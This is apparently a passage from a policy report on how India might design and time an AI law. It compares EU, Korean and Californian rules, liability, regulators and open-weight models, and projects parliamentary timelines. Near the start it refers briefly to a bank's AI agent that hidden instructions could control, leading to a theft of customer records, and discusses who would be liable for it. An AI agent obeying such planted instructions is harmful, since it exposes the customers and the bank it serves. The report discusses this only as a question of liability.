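Even a broad act might not cover the agent. The EU's high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not systems that correct addresses. The agent's developer would still have duties for the underlying model if the EU classed that model as a systemic risk. According to Cooley, financial supervisors would remain the main enforcers of the rules at the bank.

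The Californian law would not cover the breach either, but in its case because the harm is too small. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A theft of customer records is far below that level, so the developer would probably not have to report it to the state. If India copied this definition, its regulator might never learn that the same agent had failed at six other banks. Setting a lower threshold for reporting than for the other duties would solve this and add little to developers' work.

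The laws in the table are weakest on who pays. The European, Korean and Californian laws let the state fine companies, but a fine does not repay a customer or the bank. India could do better by combining quick refunds with the graded liability that the Guidelines committee favoured. The bank would repay its customers at once, then recover a share from the developer. A court might set a large share if the developer knew that hidden instructions could control its agent and did not warn the bank. The share would be small if the bank ignored such a warning and gave the agent access to records it did not need.

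### Choices that every version must make

#### Definitions

Pardhi's bill would define AI as computer systems that can perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. That definition could cover a chess program or a tax calculator. The definition matters less in a broad act if the duties depend on how a system is used, because a chess program would not count as high-risk.

A frontier act has to identify the most capable models. California does this by counting the calculations used to train a model. The count is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A definition based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. Parliament could use the count as a first filter and let the regulator add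 models that show dangerous abilities in tests.

#### Reach over foreign firms

Officials have said they want a law to apply to every company that offers AI tools in India. The parliamentary committee that asked for a comprehensive law also raised concerns about foreign models trained on Indian data. A ban on such training would be hard to enforce because a developer can copy public Indian web pages from a server abroad.

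South Korea's method is more practical. A foreign AI company must appoint a representative in the country if it has total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Under a similar rule, the Indian regulator in the bank example could question the company's representative the next morning.

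SEBI has found another way to influence companies it does not regulate. Since April 2026, according to Khaitan & Co, firms that supply trading algorithms have had to work through a registered broker, and exchanges must be able to shut off an algorithm's orders immediately. An AI act could similarly bar banks from buying AI agents from developers that refuse to share their test results.

The United States may object to any of this. Vice President JD Vance warned other governments in February 2025 against tightening rules on American technology companies. That August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered discriminatory. India needs American chips for its own AI programme, so the threat matters. India could reduce the risk by placing the same duties on Indian developers as on foreign ones.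 It could also point out, as Krishnan did in July, that the United States itself restricts access to some frontier models.

#### Regulator and penalties

MeitY, a new authority and the existing sector regulators are the obvious candidates to enforce the law. The EU divides enforcement between its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most uses. A similar split would suit India, because the RBI knows banks but has no reason to employ a large team to test models. A regulator inside MeitY would be the quickest to set up, but the same ministry would then promote AI companies, write their rules and penalise violations.

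Fines have to be large enough to deter companies. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, or about $21,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue, so the order to suspend a service is the greater threat. The EU's penalties range from 1% to 7% of global turnover, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. Pardhi's bill would allow fines of up to 50 million rupees. That is about a fifth of what a company already stands to lose from an average data breach in India, which IBM put at 255 million rupees, as Nadkarni reports.

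#### Open-weight models

If the bank had downloaded an open-weight model and built the agent itself, it would have had no supplier to question and no contract under which to recover its losses. The developer could not have repaired the copy on the bank's computers. Duties that apply after release are therefore of little use for such models. Parliament could require developers, at least those that do business in India, to test these models before publishing them.

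The law could also treat anyone who builds a product from an open-weight model as the product's developer. That would give customers somebody to hold responsible. But it would be hard on start-ups, many of which choose these models because they are cheap, and a small company cannot test a large model as thoroughly as its original developer could. An exemption for research and low-risk products would reduce the burden.

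#### Exemptions for the state

Governments often regulate themselves less strictly than they regulate companies. The EU excludes military and national security uses from its AI Act, and Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, two years after the last deadline for private companies. Pardhi's bill is nominally stricter on the government because it would require approval for AI surveillance, but the government would appoint the committee that grants approval.

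India could exempt secret military work without exempting the police or welfare offices. It could also let agencies keep sensitive details from the public but require them to show those details to a judge or an independent auditor. Without a requirement like this, someone wrongly rejected by a bank's model would have more rights than someone wrongly removed from a ration list by a government model.

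## The delayed consultation paper and the steps to an Act

Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, but MeitY had not published one when that month ended on 7 November 2026. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. Even if the paper comes out early in 2027, Parliament will probably not pass an AI law before August of that year, and August 2028 is more realistic. Most of the law's duties would take effect later still.

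### The stated reason

The 6 December headline gives no new date. In its summary, the newspaper says the delay "comes amid global concerns over AI and encryption", almost certainly referring to events of the previous week.

For two weeks in late November, rumours spread that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption. Some people on social media falsely claimed that it had broken RSA, which protects much internet traffic. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers of results that an internal research version of its model Claude had found. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use to sign data. Both are recent standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption.

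Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that cryptographers saw no immediate threat from the discovery. The attack requires vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody yet has a quantum computer that could threaten modern encryption.

Governments and companies still want to replace older encryption soon, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it years later with a better computer. *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that on 2 December eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's calls to speed up the change. Two days later CERT-In, which did not need an AI law to give such advice, advised Indian organisations to begin with public-facing systems and data that must stay private for years. It set no single deadline,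 according to Makhana Mornings' *CERT-In* (2026).

The encryption news cannot explain why MeitY missed its original deadline, since the rumours began after 7 November. It might explain part of the later delay. If officials had written the paper mainly about deepfakes and then decided it also had to cover models capable of original research in cryptography, they would have needed some weeks to rewrite it.

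However, developments in AI are unconvincing as a general reason for waiting. A consultation paper can ask open questions, so MeitY could have asked how a law should deal with models whose abilities change quickly. AI companies release stronger models every few months, and a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never publish. In October Vaishnaw had treated the growing risks of AI as a reason to legislate.

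### The data-sharing handbook

MeitY continued its work on voluntary measures in the meantime. On 31 October, a week before the paper was due, Krishnan launched a handbook on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). DEPA is a consent-checking system first used for bank records, and the Guidelines committee had considered extending it to AI training.

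Training is harder to arrange than a loan application because a lender needs one customer's records, while a developer building a model to detect tuberculosis may want a hundred thousand chest scans from many hospitals. In a design by the think tank iSPIRT, the hospitals and the developer sign an electronic contract that sets out what the developer may do. The model then trains inside a sealed computing environment. The developer can take away the trained model but never sees the scans, and added statistical noise makes it harder to recover any one patient's data from the model.

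The handbook is not binding, so a developer that already has the data can ignore it. It can still help a hospital that wants to share scans but does not know how to do so safely. Its release also suggests that MeitY can produce technical guidance more easily than a position on legislation, perhaps because guidance binds nobody and needs less agreement within the government.

### The AI and copyright committee

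The government has recently been late with another AI paper. A committee on AI and copyright in the commerce ministry's industry department finished the first part of a working paper in December 2025. The paper proposed a hybrid licensing system for AI training, according to Mondaq's *Techticker Issue 73*. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to without asking each copyright holder, and copyright holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties through a central body.

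The department opened the paper for comment on 9 December for 30 days, then added another 30, according to BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*. The committee had said it would follow the first paper within two months with a second on the output of AI systems, including whether anyone owns the copyright in an AI-generated picture. By 4 October 2026 the second paper was at least seven months late. The committee had not prepared it, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

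The committee had to cover only one area of law, while Vaishnaw wanted his paper to cover subjects from cybersecurity to skills. The committee's record therefore suggests that a delay of a few months would be unremarkable, and shows that the first paper may not lead quickly to a bill. While the committee was silent, the Delhi High Court had to give a provisional answer on AI training without any new law.

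### The steps from a paper to a law in force

An AI law would normally go through these steps:

1. **Consultation paper.** MeitY describes the problems and asks for views. No law requires this step.
2. **Draft bill.** MeitY decides what the bill should do, and the law ministry helps to put it into legal language. MeitY then publishes the draft for comment.
3. **Cabinet approval.** Other ministries comment, and the cabinet decides whether to send the bill to Parliament. The finance ministry might object to the cost of a new regulator, for example.
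4. **First house.** A minister introduces the bill in either house. The house may send it to a committee, which hears witnesses and suggests changes. Members then debate the bill, vote on its clauses and vote on the whole.
5. **Second house.** The other house must pass the same text. If the two cannot agree, the President can call a joint sitting to settle the matter.
6. **Assent.** The President signs the bill, which makes it an act. The President can return it once for reconsideration but must sign if Parliament passes it again.
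7. **Commencement.** An act often lets the government choose the date on which it takes effect, and different sections can start on different dates.
8. **Rules.** The ministry fills in the details. If the act creates a regulator, the government also has to appoint its members and hire staff.

The second step falls under the government's pre-legislative consultation policy, adopted in February 2014. It asks ministries to publish a draft bill, or at least its main elements, for a minimum of 30 days. They should explain why the bill is necessary, what it would cost, and how it might affect fundamental rights and people's livelihoods. They should also publish a summary of the comments and include it in their note to the cabinet.

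The policy lets ministries skip consultation if they record their reasons. Because the policy is not a statute, Parliament can validly pass a bill even if the government consulted nobody on it. Ministries that do consult can still disclose little. MeitY, for example, received more than 20,000 comments on its 2022 privacy draft and did not publish them.

The committee stage is optional too. At the start of the 2025 winter session, the government listed 13 bills, including several that no standing committee had examined, according to The Northlines' *LoK Sabha*. An AI bill would be a good candidate for committee scrutiny. Parliament's committee on communications and information technology already knows the subject, having presented the March 2026 report that recommended exploring a comprehensive law. The report, published by the Lok Sabha Secretariat (2026), reviews AI use ministry by ministry,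 including finance and renewable energy.

### Parliament's calendar

The next session of Parliament runs from 21 to 30 December 2026, which allows at most seven weekday sittings with Christmas off. The government's priority is its first request of the year for extra spending, according to Nagaland Post's *Parl Winter Session from Dec 21-Dec 30* (2026). The government had not published a detailed agenda by 4 December, according to Rastogi's *Parliament Winter Session* (2026).

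MeitY could not get an AI bill through this session and also follow the 2014 policy. If it had published a draft on 7 December, the 30-day comment period would have ended on 6 January, a week after the end of the session. Members can ask ministers about the delay during the session.

Parliament can move quickly. In the 2025 winter session, which had 15 sittings, the government introduced ten bills in the Lok Sabha and both houses passed eight of them, according to Naruka and Khandelwal (2026), in *Parliament Watch*. In late November 2026 the government recalled members to deal with three bills on women's representation and the redrawing of constituencies. It introduced them on 30 November, and the Lok Sabha passed them the next day. One was a constitutional amendment, which needs a special majority, and it passed by 363 votes to 166, according to Prokerala's *Winter Session of Parliament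 to commence on Dec 21*. Both houses had finished by 3 December.

An AI bill would need only a simple majority, and Parliament could pass it in a week if the government were determined to do so. The timing therefore depends mostly on how long ministers and officials take to decide what the law should contain.

### The privacy law

The DPDP Act shows how long that can take, and how much time can pass after the vote:

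| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Srikrishna committee gives the government a draft privacy bill |
| December 2019 | The government introduces a revised bill, which goes to a joint committee of both houses |
| December 2021 | The joint committee reports and proposes 81 amendments |
| August 2022 | The government withdraws the bill |
| November 2022 | MeitY publishes a new and much shorter draft |
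| 3 August 2023 | The government introduces the new bill |
| 9 August 2023 | The second house passes it |
| 11 August 2023 | The President gives assent |
| January 2025 | MeitY publishes draft rules |
| November 2025 | MeitY issues the final rules |
| May 2027 | The last duties take effect |

The whole process takes nearly nine years. The first attempt took four of those years and produced no law. It dealt with several disputed subjects, including limits on sending data abroad and the power of government agencies to exempt themselves. The second attempt took less than nine months from draft to assent, partly because MeitY had shortened the text and left many details to rules.

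Much of the time saved before the vote was lost afterwards. MeitY took 27 months to produce the rules and then gave companies another 18 to comply with the main duties. MeitY indicated in closed-door meetings that it might speed up the rollout, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law Policy 2026*. In August 2026 Krishnan ruled out extending the deadlines.

A short framework act on AI could repeat this pattern, because most of its duties would depend on rules the ministry had yet to write.

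### The online gaming act

The fastest recent precedent, also from MeitY, is the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025, which bans online games played for money. The cabinet approved the bill on 19 August 2025, and Vaishnaw introduced it the next day. The Lok Sabha passed it within hours, the Rajya Sabha passed it on 21 August, and the President signed it on 22 August.

MeitY had first tried to regulate these games through the IT Rules. Under an April 2023 amendment, industry bodies were to decide which games met its standards, but the government never approved any such body. It then chose to ban the games, saying they had led players into debt and suicide. The government has followed a similar course with AI so far, beginning with voluntary measures and rules under the IT Act before asking for a separate law.

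The gaming act was quick for reasons that mostly would not apply to AI. The government published no draft for comment, so companies had no chance to argue over the wording. A ban also needs less detail than a system of duties. Large gaming companies stopped offering money games within days because they knew what the act forbade. A law requiring "adequate" tests of AI models could not have an effect that quickly, because somebody would first have to define "adequate".

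The act passed quickly, but gaming companies challenged it in several high courts, and the Supreme Court took over the cases. The act also still needed rules, and MeitY published a draft of them in early October 2025, about six weeks after assent.

The government could use this method for a short AI law, such as one creating new offences for making sexual deepfakes. It would work poorly for a law on frontier models, because officials need information from developers to decide which tests are practical. Vaishnaw has also promised a consultation, so passing a bill without one would be harder to defend.

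### When an AI law might take effect

These precedents allow a rough estimate. The dates below are projections from December 2026, and the government has not announced any of them.

| Step | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY publishes the consultation paper | January 2027 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| Comments close | February 2027 | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| MeitY publishes a draft bill | January 2027, with the paper | November 2027 | September 2028 |
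| The bill becomes an act | August 2027 | August 2028 | After the 2029 election, if at all |
| Most duties take effect | August 2028 | August 2030 | 2031 or later |

In the **fast case**, MeitY publishes the paper and a draft bill together and allows one month for comments on both. The cabinet approves the bill by July, and Parliament passes it within days in the monsoon session, which usually runs through July and August. MeitY writes the rules quickly, and companies have to comply a year after assent. This timeline is most plausible for a narrow law.

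In the **middle case**, comments take two months, as they did for the copyright paper, and MeitY takes six more months to draft a bill. The bill then takes nine months to become an act, as the second privacy bill did. Rules and preparation take two years, but if they took as long as they did for the privacy law, most duties would not apply until May 2032.

In the **slow case**, MeitY takes a year to write the draft and Parliament sends the bill to a committee. The joint committee on privacy took two years. The Lok Sabha's term ends in June 2029, and a bill still pending there lapses when the house dissolves, so the next government would have to introduce it again.

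The middle case looks the most likely if Vaishnaw's range of subjects survives the consultation. Its timing could be up to six months too late, because Krishnan said in July 2026 that drafting would begin, and officials may already have much of a text. A serious AI incident in India could also make ministers hurry, as they did with online gaming. But the government may lose interest. It presented its plans for a Digital India Act in March 2023 and has still not introduced a bill.
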